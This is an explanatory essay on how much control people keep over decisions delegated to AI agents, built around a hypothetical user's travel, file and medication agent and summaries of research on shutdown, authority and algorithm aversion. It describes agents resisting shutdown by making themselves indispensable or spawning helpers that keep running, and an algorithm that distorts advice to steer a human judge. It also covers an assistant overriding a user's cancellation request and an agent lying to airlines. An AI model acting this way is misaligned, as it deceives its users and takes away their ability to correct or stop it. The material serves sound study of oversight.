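# Human control in decisions made with AI: what it means and how much different stakes require

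## Deciding with AI and three meanings of control

Human control over decisions made with artificial intelligence (AI) is how far people determine the decisions that an AI system helps them make or makes for them. This control is in question when a doctor reads a computer's diagnosis or a bank officer signs off an automated loan refusal. It is in question more often with AI agents, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as software systems that contain one or more AI models and operate and take actions in an environment. For example, an agent can book a hotel instead of just recommending one, as a chatbot would.

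Delegation to an AI system means giving it authority to choose or act on one's behalf, within some limits. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegating involves settling who has authority over the work and who answers for the result, as well as dividing up the job. Whoever delegates gives up some control, but it is harder to say which kind, partly because people use the word for several abilities. In the broadest sense, which Chin, Chiodo and colleagues propose in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), control is the ability to set goals and reliably reach them. They add that control comes in degrees, and that one party can have it while another in the same situation has lost it.

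In a hypothetical case, a woman called Ruth has a household agent that can rebook a flight, delete files from the family computer, and change the dose of her blood-pressure medicine by resetting an automatic pill dispenser. Agents already handle bookings and files, but changing a dose is nearer the limit of current technology. According to Tech Times' *ARPA-H Funds First FDA-Authorized AI Agent to Manage Heart Care* (2026), the ADVOCATE programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder of medical research, aims to produce an agent that monitors patients' wearable devices and adjusts their medication, with authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator. No such agent existed in June 2026. In September, Hughes (2026) reported in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* that the agency would put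 $62 million into building one. ARPA-H describes the effort as the first of its kind in the world.

### The parts of a decision

A machine can take over some of the work of deciding and leave the rest, so it helps to divide that work into parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) identified four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Someone also has to set the goal beforehand and check afterwards whether the decision worked. Adding these two tasks and narrowing analysis to listing options gives six parts: setting the goal, gathering information, listing options, choosing, acting and checking.

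Suppose an airline cancels Ruth's flight to Lisbon, where her niece is getting married on Saturday afternoon. The goal is to arrive by noon on Saturday. Gathering information means looking up seats, fares and Ruth's other appointments. The next steps are to use this information to list a few possible flights, choose one, and pay for the ticket. The last step is to check that the new ticket has the right name and date, and that the flight actually leaves.

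Ruth and the agent can divide this work in four ways. The agent can advise, finding flights and leaving Ruth to pick one and book it. It can propose a booking for approval, in which case it picks the 14:10 through Madrid, fills in the form and waits for her yes. This is human review, where a person examines a proposed action and can block it before it takes effect. The agent can also act under supervision, booking the seat while Ruth watches its progress and can step in. Or it can act alone, and Ruth learns of the booking afterward, when the boarding pass appears on her phone.

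| Part of the decision | AI advises | AI proposes for approval | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Person | Person | Person | Person, in advance |
| Gathering information | AI, often with the person | AI | AI | AI |
| Listing options | AI, often with the person | AI | AI | AI |
| Choosing | Person | AI selects, person accepts or blocks | AI, unless the person steps in | AI |
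| Acting | Person | AI, after approval | AI, unless the person stops it | AI |
| Checking | Person | Person before the action, either one after it | Person, as the work goes on | AI; the person may read a record later |

Other writers divide the range differently. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) uses two common labels. A human "in the loop" keeps the main authority to decide, and a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene. Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their approver sees fewer decisions than Ruth does when she approves every booking, because the agent turns to the user only when it hits an obstacle, such as a missing password or an action serious enough to need approval. Their observer has a very limited form of supervision and can only read the agent's activity log and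 press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues also argue that developers can choose how much an agent does without its user, however capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They treat the range of tools an agent can use as a separate design choice. Ruth could make the agent ask before it touches the pill dispenser, or she could disconnect the dispenser from the agent, and neither change would make the agent less clever. She could also choose different arrangements for different tasks, letting the same agent rebook flights alone but only advise on the dose.

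Handing over part of a task also changes the work left to the person. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation alters what the human operator does and can create new coordination work. When the agent books under Ruth's supervision, she no longer compares fares but has to watch the agent instead.

Goal-setting does not stay entirely with the person, either. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, examined 638 real conversations in which people worked with chatbots on programming, data analysis, writing or planning. They broke each goal into a desired outcome and a set of requirements small enough to check one at a time, then used a language model to trace who had introduced or prompted each requirement. Humans did 75–89% of the goal-shaping, and models did 96–99% of the execution. But the models' share of the goal-shaping grew as the goals became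 more specific, and in data analysis the models generated more requirements than the users. In Ruth's case, she asks for "Lisbon by Saturday noon", but the agent decides that fifty minutes is long enough to change planes in Madrid, and that decision may determine whether she sees the wedding.

AI systems that did more of the acting did not set more of the goals. On planning tasks, chatbots contributed about 38% of the requirements, while more autonomous agents contributed about 18%. The models named in these logs are from the GPT-4o generation, so the shares have probably changed since. When Kim and colleagues showed ten participants an analysis of their own conversations, the participants' ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample is tiny, but a shift that large is hard to explain by noise alone, and it suggests that people can be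 quite wrong about which parts of a decision they made.

### Stakes, reversibility and context

How much any of this matters depends on the stakes of the decision, meaning how much is lost, and by whom, if it is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues use "criticality" for much the same thing, the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it goes badly. The definition of stakes includes "by whom" because the loss can fall on someone who had no say. A bad flight costs Ruth money and perhaps makes her miss a wedding, while a bad deletion can destroy her husband's tax records.

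Reversibility is how fully, quickly and easily somebody can notice a wrong action and undo it. Tomašev and colleagues contrast deleting a database or emailing an outsider, which nobody can fully undo, with drafting an email or flagging a database entry. They list verifiability, the ease of checking a result, as a separate property, but in practice reversibility depends on it because people can't undo a mistake they haven't noticed. Ruth can spot a wrong date on a ticket in seconds, and a deleted file is easy to restore as long as a backup exists. The change in dose is harder to notice and to undo. Days may pass before anyone connects her dizziness with the dispenser, and restoring the old dose, though simple, would not heal a broken hip.

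Context is everything around a decision that affects what the right action is or how bad a wrong one would be. Tomašev and colleagues describe it as how much outside information, history and awareness of surroundings a task requires, and how sensitive that information is. Rebooking a flight requires Ruth's calendar. Changing a dose may well require her recent readings, her other medicines and the knowledge that she felt faint on Tuesday, which she told her sister but not the agent. Context can also change the other two properties. A computer uses the same operation to delete a duplicate photograph and the only copy of a will, though only the photograph has another copy. Missing a flight matters more before a funeral than before a weekend away.

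### Three things a person can control

Psychologists studied control long before AI agents existed, mostly by asking people how much control they thought they had. In 1987, health psychologists published a definition of perceived control that others still repeat. They defined it as the belief that one can do at least one of three things: determine one's own internal states and behaviour, influence one's environment, or bring about the outcomes one desires. When an AI agent is involved, a person can have one of these abilities without the others.

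Bringing about desired outcomes corresponds to *outcome control*, which is control over which result comes about, whoever or whatever carries out the steps. Influencing the environment and governing one's own behaviour correspond to *process control*, which is control over the options considered, the means chosen and the steps taken, including the power to stop or change them. This match is the loosest of the three, because people influence their surroundings all the time without directing any decision. Behaviour still fits best under process control, because much of the behaviour in a decision made with an agent is the agent's. Determining one's internal states corresponds to *control over internal states*, which is a person's control over their own beliefs, wants, attention and feelings while deciding.

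Unlike the psychologists' definition, which is about belief, these three kinds of control are about what a person can actually do. Haidt and Rodin (1999), in *Control and Efficacy as Interdisciplinary Bridges*, complained that researchers had assumed that people's beliefs about control are what matter, and had lost touch with the social systems in which people do or do not have it. The complaint is fair for decisions with AI, because Ruth's confidence is not enough to get her on a plane.

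It is open to dispute whether governing one's own mind is control in the same sense. *Adaption and validation of the Perceived Control of Internal States Scale (PCOISS)* divides perceived control into beliefs about external events and beliefs about one's own motivations, emotions and thoughts. Thompson and Schlehofer, in *Perceived Control*, a guide for the US National Cancer Institute, likewise separate control over the environment from control over oneself. They also describe "secondary control", in which people adjust themselves to a situation instead of changing it, as a source of their overall sense of control. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, treats secondary control as a possible consequence of perceived control, not part of it. Her caution seems right about outcomes, since accepting a flight's cancellation does not restore the flight. But it gives no reason to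 drop internal states from the list, because an AI system can affect a person's attention and beliefs whether or not it changes anything else.

### Agents, means and ends

Skinner's guide organizes more than 100 terms using two distinctions. The first is between objective control (what a person can actually bring about), subjective control (what the person believes they can bring about) and experiences of control (what the person goes through while trying). The second is between agents (who acts), means (by what method) and ends (to what result). An "agent" here is the party exercising control, and need not be software. When Ruth's software only advises, she is the agent in Skinner's sense and the software is one of her means. When the software acts alone, it takes over much of the agent's role.

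Each link between agent, means and end can hold or fail separately. Little, Oettingen and Stetsenko (1995) used an interview that asked children whether a means such as effort leads to good results at school, whether they have that means, and whether they expect to get those results. Haidt and Rodin draw on the work of the psychologist Albert Bandura to make a related point, that a person can believe an outcome depends on some behaviour and still doubt that they can manage the behaviour. Ruth may be sure that phoning the airline would get her a seat and that she would never get through the queue, yet still be confident of reaching Lisbon because the agent will deal with it. Psychologists call this proxy control, getting a result through somebody else.

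Skinner also distinguishes choice from the belief in control that it may produce. An agent that shows Ruth five flights may make her feel in control even if all five land after the ceremony.

Such gaps between belief and fact are common. *Sense of control* here means the feeling of being in control, whether or not that feeling is accurate. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, 47.5% of the participants who had no objective control over unpleasant stimuli still perceived some, and they showed milder stress responses. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* offers an explanation for such errors. People in that study often reported control over events they had not influenced, and they tended to do so when their actions happened to match what they saw. The researchers' simulations produced the same illusions from sensitivity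 to chance correlations, with no added bias towards feeling powerful. An agent that usually does what Ruth would have done anyway produces many such correlations.

A false sense of control can be pleasant and may even help with stress. But Thompson and Schlehofer cite some evidence that people who overrate their control over quitting smoking are less likely to quit. A false sense of control is also hard for the person who has it to correct, because the amount of control a person actually has is unknown in many cases, as Neupert and Bellingtier (2020) note in *Control and Cognition*.

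### Having one kind without the others

A person can have outcome control without the other two kinds. Ruth tells the agent to get her to Lisbon by Saturday noon, and it does, just as it has followed her instructions on every earlier trip. If she had named Porto, it would have got her there just as reliably. But she doesn't see the options and can't stop the booking once it starts. The agent sends her alerts all evening about fares and disappearing seats, and she can't stop reading them or worrying. She decides where she ends up, but not how she gets there or where her attention goes in the meantime. If the agent had also talked her into wanting Lisbon, even her outcome control would be in doubt, because control includes setting the goal.

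With the files, she has process control but little else. She wants to free up space without losing anything the family would miss. The agent shows her every file, offers to archive each one instead of deleting it, and deletes nothing until she agrees. She can stop the job at any time. But the file names mean little to her, and the only copy of her father's letters is in a folder called "scan_old". So although she directs each step, she cannot reliably get the result she wants. By the two-hundredth file she can no longer keep her attention on the task, even when she tries, and her beliefs about the files come from the agent's one-line descriptions, which she cannot check.

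When an agent sets her dose, she may control only her internal states. Suppose her clinic has set up the dispenser so that the agent changes the dose without asking her and she cannot override it, and her blood pressure stays high whatever the agent does. She has still read about the medicine in sources she picked and made up her own mind about the treatment, and she checks the readings once a day and then stops thinking about them. She also has a little process control, because she could refuse to swallow the pill. Real cases rarely separate the kinds of control much more cleanly than this.

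## Control over outcomes

Outcome control is the closest of the three kinds to Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which is setting goals and reliably reaching them. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions. They define a goal as a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states. Being in Lisbon by noon on Saturday is therefore one goal, whether the person gets there by plane, by train or in a friend's car.

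These conditions rule out some cases that look a little like control. A person who buys a lottery ticket has a possible goal but no reliable way to achieve it without cheating. A person who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish, but the sun would rise whatever they did.

Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what "plausible" and "reliable" mean. Their definition can therefore cover both governments and thermostats, but it isn't enough on its own to determine whether Ruth is in control. How reliable an agent has to be depends on the stakes. Ruth might be content to arrive on time on nineteen trips out of twenty, but the same success rate for her pills would mean a wrong dose on about eighteen days a year.

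The definition also separates the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to reach it. Ruth is the entity, and her system includes the agent, her phone and the airline's website. Chin and colleagues write this as a function, f(g, s), which gives "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. A person is in control of goal g if she has available a system s for which f(g, s) = yes. So Ruth can be in control of one goal but not another, even when the second is only a step towards the first.

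### Why one good result is not enough

Suppose the agent picks one of Saturday morning's flights at random, and it lands in Lisbon at 11:20. Ruth has the outcome she wanted, but she did not control it. Chin and colleagues do not count as control any success that chance alone could produce. To find out whether Ruth had control, one has to ask what would have happened if that flight had been full, Madrid had been foggy, or she had wanted to go to Porto.

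The philosopher Sven Nyholm makes a similar point in *A new control problem?* (2022). A person's control is more robust, in his terms, the wider the range of circumstances in which they keep it. Two drivers may drive equally well on a clear, dry road, but the more skilled one stays in control in bad weather and when tired, while the other may not.

A single failure is poor evidence too, because f(g, s) can be "yes" even though the goal is missed on this occasion. Ruth therefore needs a record, probably a longer one than she would guess. After twenty successful bookings in a row, a failure rate as high as 14% still can't be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level. This also assumes that the next trip will be like the last twenty. If those were all in calm weather with the same airline, they help little in predicting how the agent will handle a strike.

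### Four requirements and how each can fail

Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves, to identify four requirements for control. They also describe how control is lost when each fails.

Someone in control must be able to set goals and reset them. Goals form a hierarchy, in which the lower ones serve the higher ones. To attend a wedding, Ruth wants to be in Lisbon by noon, so she wants a seat on a particular flight. If a storm closes Lisbon airport, she can still achieve the highest goal by changing the lowest, perhaps by flying to Porto and taking a train. An agent that only keeps searching for flights to Lisbon will make her miss the wedding, because that goal no longer serves the higher one. Goal-setting fails more completely when a person can't set goals at all, like a patient in a coma, or sets only self-defeating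 ones, as someone very drunk may. Goals can also change when they shouldn't, as when researchers who set out to publish good work drift into publishing as much as possible.

Reaching a goal takes a loop of sensing, deciding, intervening and sensing again to find out what changed. With the pill dispenser, the agent reads Ruth's blood pressure, chooses a dose and releases the pills. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The readings may be too high because Ruth puts the cuff on straight after climbing the stairs. The agent may raise the dose a second time before the first increase has had time to work. Or the dispenser may jam. In a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018, which Chin and colleagues cite, an automated Uber test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or to predict her path.

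A loop can work as designed and still be too weak for its surroundings. In 1956 the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated the law of *requisite variety*: a system needs enough capacity to counter the disturbances its environment produces. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and one that measures the temperature once a year will fail in almost any weather. If Ruth's agent can book with only one airline, it cannot get her a flight when that airline's pilots go on strike. If it checks for cancellations only once a day, it may miss the spare seats. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its "intrinsic variety") from what it will actually do (its "effective variety"), and only the second counts towards Ashby's law. During the strike, an agent that could book a train but is set to book only flights is no better for Ruth than one that cannot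 book trains at all.

The remaining requirement is that the goals of a system's parts fit together. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. Suppose the household agent divides its work among smaller programs that each do their own job well. One looks for low fares and picks a 35-minute connection to save €60, which puts arriving on time at risk. Another frees up space on Ruth's phone and deletes the boarding pass that the first one saved there. Companies have had the same problem. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against the airline's policy.

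Ruth can't maximise all four at once, because the rules that keep a subordinate's goals in line usually also reduce its effective variety. If she caps the agent's spending at €300, it can't waste more than that, but it also can't buy the last seat to Lisbon at €340. She could raise the cap and accept more risk of waste, or have the agent ask her before exceeding it, which only works if she answers before the seat is sold. Chin and colleagues also think that nobody has absolute control, because no goal is certain, no loop is perfect, no system can meet every disturbance, and anybody who works through others leaves them some power.

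### Delegating to gain control

Di Nucci (2020) points out in *The Control Paradox* that people often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that it is taking control away from them. Nyholm's distinction between direct and indirect control explains part of this puzzle. A driver directly controls where a car goes by turning the wheel, while a passenger controls it indirectly by telling a willing and able chauffeur where to go. If the passenger can't drive, she has far more control over where she ends up with the chauffeur driving than she would behind the wheel.

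Before the book appeared, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) made the argument behind the paradox in *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, where they describe control as a capacity, not an activity. A security guard who watches a bank's entrance all night while robbers break in from underneath is performing the activity of control but has no real control. A good tennis player no longer needs to look at the racket, and controls the shot better than a beginner who concentrates on every movement. Similarly, when an office installs automatic lights, the staff stop switching them on and off but may gain control over their energy use, because nobody can forget to turn off the lights. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio claim that handing over the activity need not reduce control and, more strongly, that it may increase it.

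Both claims depend on people keeping overall control of the system to which they delegate. The staff have enough control over the office lights if they can reverse the decision at a department meeting, even if there is no off switch. But if the university's administrators impose the lights and the staff have no say, the staff do not control the lighting, even if they like it. Weapons require more control. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio write that a political leader who approves autonomous drones with no shutdown button may still be responsible for them but no longer controls them. They also name two risks that make direct control preferable: the automatic routine may conflict with a person's broader goals, or somebody else may take it over.

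Ruth's flights pass this test fairly easily. The agent can compare more routes than she can, she can go back to booking for herself, and she would soon notice a bad booking. The files are riskier, because the agent could read a fraudulent email and follow instructions that harm her. The pill dispenser fails the test if the clinic installed it and Ruth can't override it. The clinic may then have gained control over her blood pressure, but Ruth is in the same position as the office staff whose administrators chose the lights.

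The comparison with tennis also has a weakness. A player stops looking at the racket because she herself has become better at tennis, whereas Ruth delegates because the agent is good at booking flights. If its maker closes the service, she has to deal with the airline herself, perhaps with less practice than she used to have. Chin and colleagues count this loss of skill among the ways AI can reduce people's control. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio concede that people may delegate for reasons other than competence, such as commercial pressure. Delegation increases outcome control when the system is better at the task, pursues the person's own goals and leaves her able to take the task back. It is much less clear that it does so when one of these conditions is missing.

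### What a shutdown request can guarantee

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a mathematical account of what a person gains from being able to switch an agent off. Strictly speaking, stopping an agent is process control, but their main result is about outcomes. In their model, the agent first does something that may affect what the human sees or wants. The human then either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent responds. H = 0 means the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means the agent and any helper programs it has created have shut down. U is the value of the result to the human, with zero as a neutral level, and E is the expected, or average, value. To simplify their notation slightly, let U₀ be the value the human would get if the agent shut down, and let I be the information she has when she decides.

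Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the probability that the agent shuts down is 1. The "do" means that this holds for any request, including one she would not normally make.
- Vigilance: if E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I], then H = 0. Whenever her information implies that carrying on is worse for her, on average, than stopping, she requests shutdown. The agent has to behave in such a way that this always holds, so it can't hide a problem from her.
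- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the agent down does not leave her below the neutral level.

From these they prove that E[U] ≥ 0, so the agent does the human no harm on average. When carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down, so she gets U₀. In every other situation, she can expect to do at least as well as she would by stopping the agent. E[U] is therefore at least as large as E[U₀], and caution ensures that E[U₀] is not negative.

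Caution rules out a case that vigilance and obedience allow, in which an agent makes itself indispensable. Suppose Ruth's agent changes the settings on her medicine dispenser so that nobody else can work it. Even if Ruth is perfectly vigilant and the agent perfectly obedient, she will never ask it to stop, because stopping it would leave her without her medicine.

Carey and Everitt call an agent non-obstructive if it leaves the human at least as well off as shutdown would, even when her values and behaviour change. They prove that an agent has this property, for every change that leaves her vigilance intact, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An agent can make the right decision about when to shut down and still lack this property. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it still stops when it should because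 it has worked out what the user really prefers. If the user's preferences change so that they simply want the chatbot to obey, the expected value falls to −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

The proof guarantees only a minimum, which is much less than full outcome control. An agent that always shut down immediately would satisfy all three conditions, provided that stopping it did no harm, but it would leave Ruth at home on Saturday. To reach Lisbon reliably, she still needs everything on Chin and colleagues' list.

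The conditions are also hard to meet. Vigilance has to hold with certainty, which in practice means constant supervision. Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true values, and designers who knew those could build an agent to pursue them directly. Carey and Everitt examined three earlier design proposals and found that none produces a shutdown-instructable agent without strong assumptions. One proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent enough extra reward when it receives a shutdown request that it gains nothing by preventing the request. But an agent built this way may still create helper programs that keep running after it stops.

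The conditions also allow some manipulation. They prevent the agent from deceiving or threatening the human to avoid shutdown, but it could still influence her mood or her other wishes if it did enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power.

### Whether more control is always better

Nyholm doubts the assumption, made in much writing on AI safety, that people should have as much control over AI as they can get. He divides control into several aspects: whether a thing follows a person's values or instructions, and whether the person can understand, monitor, intervene in, and change or stop it. Someone who had all of these in full, in every circumstance, would have maximum control. Usually, though, each aspect is limited, and different people hold different ones. Ruth can stop her agent, for instance,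 but its developer understands it better.

One of his reasons for doubt is practical. He takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger in a self-driving car on a highway tells it to stop. If the car follows every order directly, it may stop in the middle of the road and cause a crash. Because the passenger has so much control over what the car does at each moment, she has less control over whether she gets home. The example is also a problem for a strict rule of obedience. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an abrupt switch-off can be dangerous, for instance when a system runs an electricity network, and suggest that a good shutdown would hand control back responsibly, which for the car presumably means pulling over first.

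Nyholm's other reason is moral, and depends on who is controlling whom. Many philosophers consider self-control good in itself, but controlling another adult is usually wrong. If an AI system pursues its user's goals, it may be reasonable to see it as an extension of the user's agency, and then controlling it is a kind of self-control. But Nyholm thinks complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person could symbolise one person's domination of another, even though he is sceptical that robots will ever really be persons. Since it might be unsafe not to control such a robot, he calls this a dilemma, and he would prefer to avoid it by not building humanoid robots without a very strong reason.

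Vacek replies, in Chin and colleagues' summary, that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. This seems right, and it weakens both of Nyholm's worries. An employer can direct an employee's work without wronging her, as long as that control stops at the job, so the objection to controlling a person may apply only to complete control. Complete control would also defeat the purpose of delegating, because an agent that needed Ruth's instructions for every click would save her no work. It is harder to say where the limits should lie. To control the outcome, at least, Ruth doesn't need to direct every step, but she must be able to set the goal, change it and take the task back.

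### Getting the result without a say in the method

Ruth could have all of that and still object to how the agent gets her to Lisbon. Suppose she discovers that it has been getting her there on time on every trip by falsely telling airlines that she is on her way to a funeral. Her outcome control was excellent, but she had no say in the lie and would have forbidden it if asked.

Defenders of a purely outcome-based view could answer that she set the wrong goal. A goal can be any set of states she wants, so she could have asked to be in Lisbon by noon without anyone having lied on her behalf. She can rule out methods this way if she thinks of them in advance, but she is unlikely to think of them all. Changing the goal doesn't help at all if she wants to choose the flight herself, because an agent that picks the same flight she would have picked has still made the choice for her.

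## Control over the process

Ruth can direct how she gets to Lisbon in several ways besides choosing the flight herself. She can choose the inputs or the method, for instance by telling the agent to leave out an airline that once lost her luggage and to rank flights by punctuality instead of price. She can ask to see the options. She can edit the result, swapping the aisle seat for a window before the agent pays. She can stop the agent midway, or take over and finish the booking on the airline's website.

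She can have any of these powers without the others, but some are not much use alone. If she can edit the booking but hasn't seen the options, she may get a better seat on the 14:10 through Madrid and never learn that a direct flight leaves at 15:00. If she can stop the agent but can't take over because the airline's phone line closes at eight, stopping it leaves her without a flight. The powers also end at different times. She can edit a dose only until she swallows it, and she has to give instructions about punctuality before the search, when she may not have thought of them.

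### Intervening without ending the job

People can interrupt an agent or take over from it without ending its work. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should let people temporarily change what an automated process does and then have it resume. An emergency stop button doesn't allow this because it ends the process.

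Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. If the driver sees small children approaching, she can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree, she can steer briefly herself, or set it to change direction earlier just this once. The automation then takes over again, so she can't forget to switch it back on.

The same idea applies to systems that decide case by case. Suppose a factory's maintenance system detects pressure fluctuations in a pump and calls for a replacement. The operator can reject the alert. She can also raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a fault, then check whether past alerts that proved correct would still have appeared. This lets her correct the system and learn how far to trust it.

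Intervenability, in Herrmann's sense, requires an interface that combines these possibilities. People must be able to look selectively at what the process is doing, see which interventions are available, and quickly start, finish or undo one. They also need some explanation of the system's behaviour. A driver whose car is heading for the tree should know whether a camera is dirty or the car doesn't account for tree roots, because cleaning the camera helps only in the first case. For Ruth, intervenability might mean being able to set a two-hour minimum for connections on this trip without changing her standing instructions.

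Herrmann does not want people to watch everything. If users had to intervene repeatedly, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the system. That seems right, but even rare interventions depend on someone noticing when they are needed.

### Formal and real authority

Ruth can use her powers only on what she sees, and an agent that lists the options largely determines what she sees. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), they argue that real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A manager may have every right to reject a subordinate's proposal, but if she knows only what is in the proposal, she will usually sign it.

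Suppose forty flights could get Ruth to Lisbon in time, and the agent shows her three, with a short reason for each. She has formal authority, because the agent can't book without her approval. But the agent has already ruled out thirty-seven flights, and if the remaining three are all with one airline, she can choose little more than the departure time. How much real authority she has lost depends on how hard it is to see the other flights. A button that shows all forty would restore much of it, if she has time to go through them and knows what to look for.

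Somebody decided how the software ranks flights, so the authority Ruth lost has not simply passed to the software. Park writes about companies that buy an AI model from a vendor and use it to support management decisions. The vendor trains the model, the company writes the prompts and workflows, and the employees ask the questions. Neither the company nor its employees can undo the training. Park calls this "stacked delegation", meaning that the company hands judgement to a system whose limits an outsider has set.

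To find out how tight those limits are, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production or keep running and monitor. In each dilemma, one option fitted the values that vendors typically train into their models, such as safety and honesty. Park ran every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure towards the other option: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model favoured the option that fitted vendors' values under neutral wording but chose it less than half the time under pressure. A version of Meta's Llama model without the vendor's final training reversed in 67% of eligible cases, and the version with that training in 9%. Two small commercial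 models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, reversed in 25% and 2%.

The training also changed whose interests the models put first. When Park asked the Llama models to rank five groups affected by a decision, the untrained version ranked shareholders first 69% of the time, and the trained version did so 28% of the time. Customers came first 8% of the time before training and 42% after.

These results show that a company can inherit priorities it did not choose, but they don't show that it has lost control of its decisions. Park measured what the models recommended, and a manager could still have overruled them. Some of the rigidity is also good for the people who eat the food. The pressure was only a sentence or two long, and a company with a good reason could give the models far more context.

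### Steering through recommendations

How far a recommendation can determine somebody else's decision is partly a mathematical question. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, model an algorithm that advises a "judge", their name for any human who makes the final decision. The algorithm may exaggerate or understate its advice to get the decision its designer considers ideal. All the quantities lie between 0 and 1:

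- x is everything the algorithm knows about a case, and A(x) is the part of it that the judge uses.
- f(x) is the ideal decision, as the algorithm's designer sees it.
- n is the recommendation, and g(n, A(x)) is the decision the judge makes after seeing it.

The algorithm has *full control* of the judge in case x if at least one possible recommendation n, true or false, would lead the judge to the ideal decision, so that g(n, A(x)) = f(x). It lacks full control only if the ideal decision lies outside the range of decisions the judge is willing to make in such a case. For example, if the ideal decision is 0.8 but the judge never goes above 0.7 for a certain group of people, no recommendation will lead him to it.

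In Xu and Dean's example, an algorithm correctly estimates that a loan applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying. The loan manager, like many people, underrates high probabilities. He treats a probability n as g(n) = √n / (√n + √(1 − n)), which amounts to taking the square root of the odds. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, which he treats as 2 to 1, or 0.67, so an honest recommendation makes him too cautious. To get him to act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to give him odds of 16 to 1, so it recommends 0.94.

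The same method can correct for a judge who treats groups differently. In another example, a judge deciding on release before trial is more lenient towards women. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a man and a woman, the algorithm recommends 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman. The judge has formal authority because he signs both decisions and keeps his full right to refuse, but whoever chose f has much of the real authority.

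Xu and Dean prove that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can use past cases to estimate g, which describes how the judge responds, even if all its earlier recommendations were honest. In the loan example, this works if some applicants who looked the same to the manager received different recommendations and the past cases varied enough in other ways.

The algorithm loses full control over the decision once the judge realises that it is offsetting his adjustments. Suppose he wants to double the odds for everyone in some group, and the true figure for one of them is 0.5. An honest recommendation leads him to 0.67. The algorithm learns this and recommends 0.33, which he turns back into 0.5. Once he works out that 0.33 stands for 0.5, he decides on 0.67 again, so the algorithm has to recommend 0.2. If both sides keep adjusting, the algorithm eventually recommends 0 for nearly everyone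 and its advice becomes worthless. Xu and Dean also analyse a version in which both sides anticipate each other from the start. There the algorithm can convey only a range that contains the right answer, so it can't steer the judge precisely, but he gets vaguer information.

Xu and Dean's model describes a limiting case more than a typical one, because it assumes that the algorithm knows the ideal decision exactly and that the judge has no information of his own. They cite studies in which risk-assessment tools had little overall effect on American judges' decisions. But nobody built those tools to steer judges, so their weak effect offers little reassurance about a system designed to do so.

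Assistants can steer people with words as well as numbers. In an experiment with 360 people, *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested assistants that put their picture of a user from earlier exchanges ahead of the user's latest instruction. In one condition, users asked to cancel an arrangement, but the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it. Users still had to send the letter themselves, and 75% did. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction instead, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked.

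The 75% probably overstates the problem, because some people may have decided that a suspension suited them. Only 11 of those who sent the letter said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Still, those 11 had the final say and sent a letter that did something other than cancel.

### What people do with the power to edit

Much of the experimental work on process control tests whether it makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's tendency to reject an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Participants used nine facts about each high-school student to predict how the student had ranked on a mathematics test, and earned more for accuracy. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles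 on average. If they chose the model, some had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

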